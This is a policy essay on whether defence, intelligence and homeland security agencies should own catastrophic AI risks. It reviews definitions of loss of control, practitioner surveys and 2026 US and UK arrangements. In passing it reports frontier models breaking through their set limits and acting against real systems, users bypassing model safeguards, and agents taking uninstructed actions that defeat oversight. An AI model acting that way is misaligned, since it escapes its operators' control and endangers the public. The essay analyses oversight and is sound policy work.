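# Should National Security Agencies Own Low-Likelihood, Catastrophic AI Risks?

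## Rare catastrophes, deep uncertainty and what owning a risk means

A low-likelihood catastrophic risk is an event that people judge improbable in any given year but that would do very great harm, from thousands of deaths upward. Governments have long planned for such events, including reactor accidents, pandemics and large terrorist attacks. In the 2020s some researchers and officials added artificial intelligence to the list. People then argued over whether responsibility for these AI risks should go to the defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies, to a civilian body, or to nobody in particular. In the United States this became a dispute over authority in 2026. Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity, the power to designate AI models whose cyber capabilities call for special handling.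 In October the White House put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

### The events in question

The debate is mostly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators intended and they cannot readily stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and treats malicious use separately. Its remaining category, systemic risks such as effects on jobs, hardly figures in the debate over security agencies.

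Security analysts' usual methods suit deliberate misuse of AI better than loss of control over it. Analysts commonly treat risk as a function of threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, applies this scheme to AI. A terrorist using a chatbot is a familiar kind of threat, because the intent is old and only the capability is new. When software escapes its operators' control, there may be no enemy, and analysts have to decide whether a machine can count as the one who acts.

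Writers also disagree about what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it confines the subject to catastrophic and existential cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models uses a broader definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), that covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries have a common definition clear enough to act on. An agency whose mandate used the European wording might open a file every few weeks, while one whose mandate used the stricter wording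 might wait decades for its first case and would have to judge its own readiness without one.

Severity needs its own scale. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) ranks crises by how well a state can cope with them. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in human extinction. Because the ranking depends on a state's ability to cope, preparation can change a crisis's category as well as its damage. The same outbreak could be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in a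 less prepared neighbour.

CNAS wanted the two upper categories kept apart because arguments about extinction were drawing attention away from nearer dangers. It pointed out that many AI catastrophes are variants of things the US government already treats as security priorities, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial meltdown. In June 2024 it also judged that existing AI systems did not yet obviously and significantly change catastrophic risk in any single domain. That judgement now looks dated. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models would help, but the companies had not been in that position in 2024.

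### Known odds, disputed odds and deep uncertainty

An insurer who covers a million drivers knows from past claims roughly how many will crash next year. If one in twenty makes a claim and the average claim costs $5,000, the expected cost is 0.05 × $5,000, or $250 a driver, and the insurer can set a premium. This is ordinary risk, where the odds are reliable and the losses are easy to price, even though nobody knows which drivers will crash. Paul K. Davis, in a 2012 paper for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department, calls this condition normal uncertainty and gives the odds in poker as an example. He also warns that American officials use "risk" in a different sense. When they move money from one capability to another, they say they are accepting more risk in the capability that lost it.

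In other cases analysts can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach firm probabilities to them. An example is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Everyone accepts degrees as the scale for the outcomes, but scientists have published differing probability distributions over it. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, classifies known outcomes with imprecise probabilities as "Knightian or deep uncertainty" and traces the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who described it in 1921.

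Other authors keep the term deep uncertainty for something wider. By the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that describes how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
- the probability distributions for its key variables;
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

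A catastrophic loss of control over AI meets all of these conditions. FAS describes camps that disagree on the model: one thinks current AI is overrated, another thinks it is a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and another expects systems more capable than humans and perhaps beyond human control. Because the camps disagree about what kind of thing they are forecasting, averaging their estimates yields a number that none of them believes.

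*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 111 American security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these respondents, 87 percent had served or were serving in the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent and clustered towards the ends. Asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership, 35 percent of respondents said less than one percent, 12 percent said 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to give a figure.

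### How unlikely is "low-likelihood"?

Figures like these make "low-likelihood" a doubtful description. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent of respondents chose 10 percent or more. Most chose lower figures, typically between one and five percent, and a majority put the probability of human extinction below one percent. Of the 56 people who estimated both the risk and the highest risk they would accept, 45 percent put the risk above their limit and another 16 percent put both in the same range.

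Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. If the chance of an event is the same every year, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Ten percent over the 24 years to 2050 is then about 0.4 percent a year, and three percent is about 0.13 percent, or one chance in 800. Someone can think an AI catastrophe is improbable next year but alarmingly likely within a career. The median for loss of control converts to almost 4 percent a year, which few planners would call low. But that question was about AI operating outside human control and did not specify any deaths, so a respondent could consistently give a high answer to it and a low one to the question about 10 million dead.

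A good number of the experienced security officials surveyed reject the label "low-likelihood", but the survey cannot establish what share of all officials do. The researchers sent 350 invitations, recruiting through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and they concede that people who already regard AI as an important issue may be over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. The answers are also opinions about odds that nobody has been able to measure.

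The survey also closed on 15 July 2026, before the public learned of incidents that July and August in which frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems. The incidents arguably count as loss of control under the European wording but not under the stricter one. They make it harder to dismiss the whole category as speculation, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of mass death, which depends on further steps that none of them included.

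### Who the security agencies are

The national security community consists of a state's defence, intelligence and homeland security bodies, together with the White House or cabinet staff who coordinate them. In the United States it includes the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) and the NSA within it, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the National Security Council, and the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber-defence agency, CISA. The community's boundaries are not clearly defined. The Energy Department funds civilian science but also owns three nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy before 2026, acquired a large cybersecurity role within months.

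These bodies have more money than civilian regulators. The Defense Department spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's June 2026 guide for people considering government work, highlights the department's enormous research budget and its influence as a dominant buyer of military technology. The guide also describes the NSA as having some of the government's strongest technical cyber talent. But not every security body has this much capacity. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House has a few dozen people.

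A second difference is that security agencies can work in secret. They can use intelligence about foreign programmes and keep their own tests classified, as the NSA will do with the benchmark it is helping to develop for models' cyber capabilities. A civilian regulator normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court, but American law exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from the usual notice-and-comment procedure.

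Whether an agency is labelled a security agency does not reliably indicate its legal powers either. Intelligence agencies may spy abroad and military commands may conduct cyber operations, but neither power lets an official keep a company's product off the domestic market, as the Food and Drug Administration can do with a drug. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, is civilian but not a regulator, and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Yet the Commerce Department itself used export controls in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

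Officials also probably learn which mistakes to fear from the blame they receive. After a surprise attack, legislators ask intelligence agencies why they did not see it coming. Product regulators are criticized both for letting dangerous products through and for holding useful ones back. A security agency has strong reasons to take a hostile state or a terrorist group seriously on thin evidence, but weaker reasons to worry about an accident in an American laboratory or a year's delay in getting a beneficial model to hospitals.

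### Six tasks that one owner may or may not hold

To own a risk is to be the body answerable for it. The phrase suggests a single job, but the work divides into six tasks:

1. **Estimating the threat**: judging who or what could cause the event, by what route, and how likely it is.
2. **Testing models**: finding out what a given system can do and how it behaves under pressure.
3. **Setting thresholds**: fixing the level of capability at which extra precautions begin.
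4. **Deciding on release**: permitting, delaying or forbidding a model's deployment.
5. **Preparing countermeasures**: stockpiling vaccines, patching software, hardening power grids.
6. **Responding to incidents**: detecting an event under way, containing it and restoring order.

Legislators and presidents have repeatedly assigned one of these without the others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. A department can make that estimate without having the power to stop a release. California's Senate Bill 53 assigns part of incident response to private firms by requiring frontier developers to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control.

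The 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains. Participating developers are asked to make such a model available to the government for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. So the NSA sets the thresholds and has a large part in the testing, but it cannot decide whether a model is released, because developers take part voluntarily. Other agencies do most of the work on countermeasures. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws, and CISA can order civilian federal agencies to strengthen their defences, according to Horizon. CAISI has testing experience but only a consulting role on the benchmark.

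Both ways of dividing the tasks have drawbacks. An agency that writes a standard and also applies it has no outside check on its errors. If several agencies hold one task each, a warning from the agency that estimates the risk can go to one with no power to act on it, or to no one.

### Attention and ownership

Much of the writing cited in favour of security agencies supports a role short of ownership. The clearest case is a primer from CNAS, which argues that catastrophic AI risks "demand attention from the national security community". CNAS recommends that the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and other agencies, explore those risks more fully. It also recommends better model testing, and plans for AI catastrophes that begin abroad. It does not propose that a security agency take charge of testing or decide which models a company may release, and it warns practitioners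 against fixating on worst cases at the expense of a technology that the country needs. All of its recommendations are compatible with a civilian body taking the lead.

Proposals for sharing information go further. *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls for a central federal hub where intelligence agencies, CAISI and the agencies that defend networks would exchange information on AI risks. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that several proposals converge on stronger information-sharing channels between government and industry. A hub would own part of one task, estimating the threat, and the other five could stay where they are now.

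Some authors do argue about ownership in the full sense, and not all of them have military or intelligence agencies in mind. FAS writes that CAISI should "lead or own many of these activities", which include model security, access controls and incident reporting for the most capable systems. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into CAISI+, a national body for extreme AI risks.

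An inquiry after a disaster would show the difference between owning a risk and only owing it attention. An agency that owed the risk attention could produce its memos and exercises, while an owner would have to explain why the task was not done. By that standard, the security practitioners in the 2026 survey described a community that gives AI risks plenty of attention but has few owners for them. 85 percent worked on AI risks and opportunities as part of their jobs, but 59 percent named speed of response among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. In their written answers, respondents also pointed out that no mechanism existed for acting on a warning sign of lost control.

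## Which agencies hold which responsibilities in 2026

The American government's first body for testing frontier models was civilian. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

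President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute kept operating. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and its work moved towards capabilities that matter to national security, such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department, so a civilian office with a security remit was already examining dangerous models when officials began to argue in 2026 over who should do so.

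### Mythos and the dispute of spring 2026

The Treasury acquired its new role in AI policy through the events surrounding Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model discovered more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let vetted organisations use it for cybersecurity testing. Horizon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, after he and Vice President Vance had questioned technology executives about the security of their models.

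Three groups inside the administration then disagreed about what to do. The Commerce Department wanted to keep testing at CAISI. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate frontier models before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Pro-industry aides argued that any regulation could make American companies lose their lead. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later its staff removed the announcement from NIST's website on unexplained instructions. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since Horizon still described CAISI in June as having voluntary agreements with the frontier developers.

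Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The postponement reportedly followed phone calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Industry allies had objected that the order would repeat the Biden order's approach.

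Reports of the abandoned draft differ somewhat, possibly because there was more than one draft. Axios obtained a text that, according to The Next Web, would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required companies with the most powerful systems to report to the government. Politico also obtained a copy. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) compared Politico's copy with the signed order and found that the requirement for the Commerce Secretary to work through NIST's director was new. The order that Trump signed does not name CAISI, and it mentions NIST only as a body to consult.

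### Executive Order 14409, section 3

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government networks and other important computer systems. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the procedure for frontier models.

The Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director) share the design work. They must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (through NIST's director). The order ranks none of the three lead officials above the others at this stage, though commentators have often put the NSA at the head of the group. Ropes &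 Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), for instance, describes a consortium led by the NSA, while the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the benchmark but the Treasury first for the framework.

The agencies' first job is a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. This process produces the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model had met the threshold without learning exactly what the threshold was. The threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or one that resisted being shut down, would not meet it unless the model was also unusually good at breaking into computers.

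The order's next sentence gives the NSA its special authority: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". "Determination" could mean the choice of the threshold or the decision that a particular model has crossed it. Most readers, including Washington Technology, take it to cover decisions about particular models. If it covers only the threshold, the order does not name anyone to apply that threshold. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, CISA's director and other War Department representatives. This second list omits the Commerce Department, NIST and the Treasury. NIST, the agency with the most experience of testing models for the public, therefore has a say in building the benchmark but is not guaranteed one in how it is used.

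The agencies' other job is to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it a developer would be able to do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
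3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access, so as to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners. Several news reports instead describe it as a period before public release, which could come weeks or months later. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and does not prescribe any test during that time or any consequence if officials find something alarming. Officials can use the time to repair vulnerable systems before more people have the model. They can also ask a company to wait, but the order does not let them require it.

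Section 3(c) of the White House order bars officials from reading the section as authority for compulsory licences or advance approval of new models, at any stage from development to distribution. The NSA's director can designate a model without its developer's consent, so Breaking Defense (2026) is partly right to describe the agency's oversight as something developers cannot opt out of. But designation does not oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and without the model the NSA would have much less to benchmark.

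### What the order left open

On 9 July, the Congressional Research Service said the order could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies set narrow criteria, or if the review period is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse for software flaws that it was to lead. It was also unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark. Some of these points could be settled by the 1 August deadline, but funding depends on Congress.

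Another gap concerns timing, because the order's access rules apply to models that a company plans to release. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, points out that a company could therefore use a more capable model internally for months before officials had any access to it. The paper estimates that in early 2026 the models in use inside the leading companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The order's clause on models "under development" might help, but it does not settle whether the government would test such models or only discuss them. The paper suggests that officials read the clause to include internal models, or that the President require access or regular reports. The gap is serious for the risk of lost control, because a system can escape its limits during training, long before anyone plans to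 sell it.

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the security agencies' own use of AI. It gave the same group of agencies more work. The Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI, according to Horizon, and the NSA's AI Security Center is to partner with willing companies to protect their technology from theft. The Energy Department, which the executive order left out, received several assignments, including a "test range" for national security uses of AI. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department.

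### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department, whose role the order had reduced, made the government's strongest intervention of the year. On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to foreign persons. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with reduced capabilities in cyber operations, biology and AI research. Lutnick used the department's export-control powers after officials learned that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' cyber capabilities. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

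The letter prohibited access to the models for every foreign person and every entity outside the United States, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to the America First Policy Institute, which relies on a reportedly leaked copy. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users, including Americans. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model, but the letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. The company may have had little practical choice, since a service with so many users would find it hard to establish everyone's nationality overnight.

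On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply the models to specific trusted partners and their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the episode began, following what it considered further progress on safeguards.

The intervention was legally compatible with an order that disclaims mandatory licensing. Section 3(c) limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export controls. Export controls are a crude tool for managing catastrophic risk because they restrict who receives a technology. A model that was dangerous in anyone's hands, or that might escape its operator's control on an American server, would be just as dangerous after all foreigners had lost access. But the episode shows that a civilian department can interrupt a release within hours on security grounds,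 a power the order did not give the NSA.

### The October incident practices

By October the civilian testers had recovered some of their standing. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions as well as answer questions. Trump had by then ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI, a civilian centre that the June order had not mentioned, developed the practices with the NSA and CISA.

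*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives American agencies their first official definition of losing control. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. An agent that attacks a bank because doing so helps it finish its assigned task has therefore caused a control incident, whereas an attack by an agent that a criminal has hijacked is an ordinary cyberattack.

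This definition is much closer to the European Union's wording than to the stricter one that Bengio and colleagues use. It requires neither deaths nor difficulty in regaining control, so an agent that escapes its test environment for only an hour can still count. The agencies will therefore hear of more cases, and can learn from small failures before a large one. The definition also depends on the operator's own rules, so agents have fewer limits to break if a careless company sets few. Officials still have some room to object because the definition includes the word "implicit".

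The ninth practice is to notify the government, but companies are not required to do so. The practices also do not designate an agency to take over when a company cannot contain its own system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its subjects for future work include "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among those who develop, deploy and use the models.

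### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the War Department's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles, according to Trump's announcement, reprinted in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The choice put an intelligence official at the top of AI policy, but Clayton is not a career intelligence officer. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Senate confirmed him as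 intelligence chief only in July.

The other members include Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Most of what the public knows about the force's charter comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times relays in *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The force is to review AI-related risks and the current arrangements for reporting hacks, breaches and other incidents, then recommend how the government could strengthen its response under existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the primary vehicle for managing risks. No existing authority lets an agency license AI models in general, so a force that stays within its charter can rearrange agencies' existing powers, but a new power over the release of models would have to come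 from Congress.

The force has 120 days to report. Its subjects include what responsibility the federal government should have over AI, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or nearer the middle of February if it began when the force started work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that the force had started work and had told AI companies to report incidents. After the deadline, the force may continue its work, or the President may transfer its functions to an agency. That choice could settle who owns these risks in the longer term.

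No report appears to have been public by 17 November, six months after the order. That day, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Michael Rounds urged Clayton, the intelligence chief, to begin a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks. In their letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), they asked for a plan that would "assign agency responsibilities" and specify the resources and authorities to carry them out. They wanted civilian agencies to do much of the work, with NIST leading the development of security standards for defensive AI agents and CISA speeding the adoption of defensive tools.

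The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to the National Law Review, it targets misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct. Prosecution can deter some misuse, but it usually comes after the harm and is much less useful when a system escapes control and no person intended the harm.

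### The British arrangement

The United Kingdom has kept the testing of frontier models in one civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute. The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. The institute also studies how people might lose control of advanced systems.

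Because of its security remit, the institute works regularly with the defence ministry's science laboratory, with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The main contrast with the United States is that GCHQ lends its expertise to a civilian institute, whereas the director of the NSA makes the formal determination with advice from civilian testers.

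Like CAISI, the British institute is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot keep a model off the market. No British official has a power like the one Trump gave the NSA's director to designate models. For emergencies in general, the Cabinet Office maintains the national risk assessment, and the government assigns each risk to a lead department. Most hazards therefore have a formal owner, but leading on AI policy does not give a department the staff or legal powers to stop a runaway AI system.

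The table lists the six tasks and the bodies responsible for each in late 2026. "Nobody" means that no public body had standing responsibility for the task, even if companies performed it.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the threat | Director of National Intelligence for foreign AI; Super Intelligence Force for a single review. **Nobody** for loss of control over American models | Cabinet Office for the national risk assessment; AI Security Institute for research on AI risks |
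| Testing models | CAISSI, by agreement with developers; NSA, Treasury and CISA for the classified cyber benchmark | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers |
| Setting thresholds | Director of the NSA, for cyber capabilities. **Nobody** for biological capabilities or loss of control | **Nobody**: developers set their own |
| Deciding on release | **Nobody** in general; the Commerce Department can bar foreign access through export controls | **Nobody**: developers decide |
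| Preparing countermeasures | Treasury and CISA for software flaws; health agencies for outbreaks; CAISSI, NSA and CISA for voluntary guidance on control incidents | National Cyber Security Centre for cyber defence; health agencies for outbreaks; AI Security Institute for research on control |
| Responding to incidents | CISA and the FBI for cyberattacks. **Nobody** for containing an AI system that its developer cannot stop | National Cyber Security Centre for cyberattacks; lead departments and the Cabinet Office for other emergencies. **Nobody** specifically for loss of control |

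## The case for giving these risks to security agencies

No public body in Washington or London has the job of containing an AI system that its developer cannot stop, and several other tasks have no owner either. Supporters of the security agencies think those agencies could fill many of the gaps. Their argument is strongest as a chain of five premises:

1. The worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm, so a government should organise around them even though they are improbable.
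2. Companies and ordinary regulators deal mostly with frequent harms and prepare too little for rare ones.
3. Security bodies receive money to prepare for events that may never happen.
4. They know secrets about adversaries that nobody else is allowed to see.
5. They can build dangerous capabilities in order to work out defences against them.

The premises about worst outcomes and weak incentives show at most that some public body should act. The case for choosing a security agency rests on money, secrets and dangerous research.

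### The Hoover essay

The fullest statement of the case is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. It proposed that the United States and its allies start a programme of intelligence and defence work on AI in 2025. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade; and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who previously led technology policy at the National Security Council.

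In a Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow divided the national security agenda for AI into three parts. One is military uses, such as finding targets, which the essay leaves aside. Another is the safety of private products, which becomes a security matter only when a product could enable something that might kill thousands of people. The third is what the worst people in the world could do with frontier AI. A hostile state might train a model on satellite telemetry for a purpose no company would consider, and officials could test every American product without learning anything about that model.

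Testing a company's AI product before release resembles what regulators do with drugs and aircraft, while working out what a hostile state might build is closer to intelligence work. Both jobs need the most advanced models and help from the companies that make them, but an intelligence agency could lead the study of hostile tools without taking over the testing of commercial ones.

Zelikow and colleagues would make the government formally responsible for evaluating two threats: hostile use of the most advanced models, and loss of control of a highly capable model whose aims differ from what its makers intended. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all mental tasks, and they take no position on how close or how dangerous it is. Asked about AI that goes rogue, Zelikow said that some people think the danger very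 serious and others do not, and that "we don't know who's right". He concluded that the government should evaluate the threat now, so that it can get ready if the danger proves real. He did not want a ban on research, which he thought would probably be futile. The essay also proposes a playbook of options for when AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement, and continuing access to the most advanced models so that officials can judge when to use the playbook.

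Zelikow treats ignorance as a reason to gather information. That makes sense if investigating is fairly cheap and if tests reveal the danger before it does its damage. Schmidt's other work casts doubt on the second condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of fully automated AI research without risking disaster. If this is correct, a government would have to set some limits before its evaluators could tell whether the danger was real. The Hoover essay leaves such limits for governments to decide on later, when they are better informed.

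### Fission and private companies

Zelikow compares AI with nuclear fission. Governments did not try to ban fission research after the discovery, and in his account this gave the American government a grave responsibility to stay at the forefront of that research, including work on weapons. Otherwise, an adversary might gain a world-historical advantage, or a small group might kill millions before officials realised the danger existed. By the same reasoning, a government that declines to ban frontier AI has to understand it at least as well as its enemies do.

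He also says the analogy fails in one respect, because governments did the main work and had the main capabilities in the nuclear case, whereas companies have both in AI. The essay raises further doubts about borrowing from arms control. It calls it premature to divide the world formally into nuclear-style "haves" and "have nots" because the supposed haves have not settled their own principles. It also notes that Washington and Moscow took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

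A security agency cannot own AI risk as the wartime government owned the atomic bomb, because it neither employs the people who develop AI nor controls the machines they use. Zelikow and colleagues instead propose a public-private partnership. Its central institution would be an intermediary that works inside and outside the frontier companies, learning from their research while protecting their intellectual property. Companies would do most of the technical work under contracts long enough to justify heavy investment, with contributions from national laboratories and universities. Some companies might set up subsidiaries for this work, though doing so would split their organisations.

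The authors do not want the partnership to rely heavily on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", but they point out that the president already has coercive powers. The Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards defence needs, would let him claim chips, software and electricity for the work and demand information about what companies are doing. In principle, he could use it to require some of the access that the 2026 executive order leaves to companies' consent.

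A government that relies on a few companies for its defence also has an interest in their profits. The essay acknowledges this and suggests rules to stop favoured companies from using public support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Even with those rules, officials who depended on a company's next model to study enemy weapons might be slow to report that the same model was too dangerous to sell.

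The essay sets out the best-developed plan for a defensive AI programme. Despite its martial title, it leaves the civilian AI safety institutes in the lead, while giving security agencies a great deal to do. The essay is "reluctant to second-guess" British and American officials, who prefer this arrangement, and it adds reasons of its own. The companies' best staff come from many countries and will want to believe that the work makes more than one of those countries safer. The habits and rules of national security work, including controls on arms exports, tend to obstruct cooperation among allies. Civilian leadership may also help to keep political support in the coalition.

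### Worst cases and weak incentives

The premise about worst outcomes is largely arithmetic, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as ten thousand certain deaths. It applies to all six tasks but gives no reason to prefer one agency over another for any of them. A civilian testing centre can organise its work around the worst case as easily as an army can. CNAS uses a version of the premise to call for attention from security practitioners, and adds that people absorbed in debates about bias or extinction can overlook the catastrophes in between. That is a good reason for security agencies to monitor these risks, even if another body owns them.

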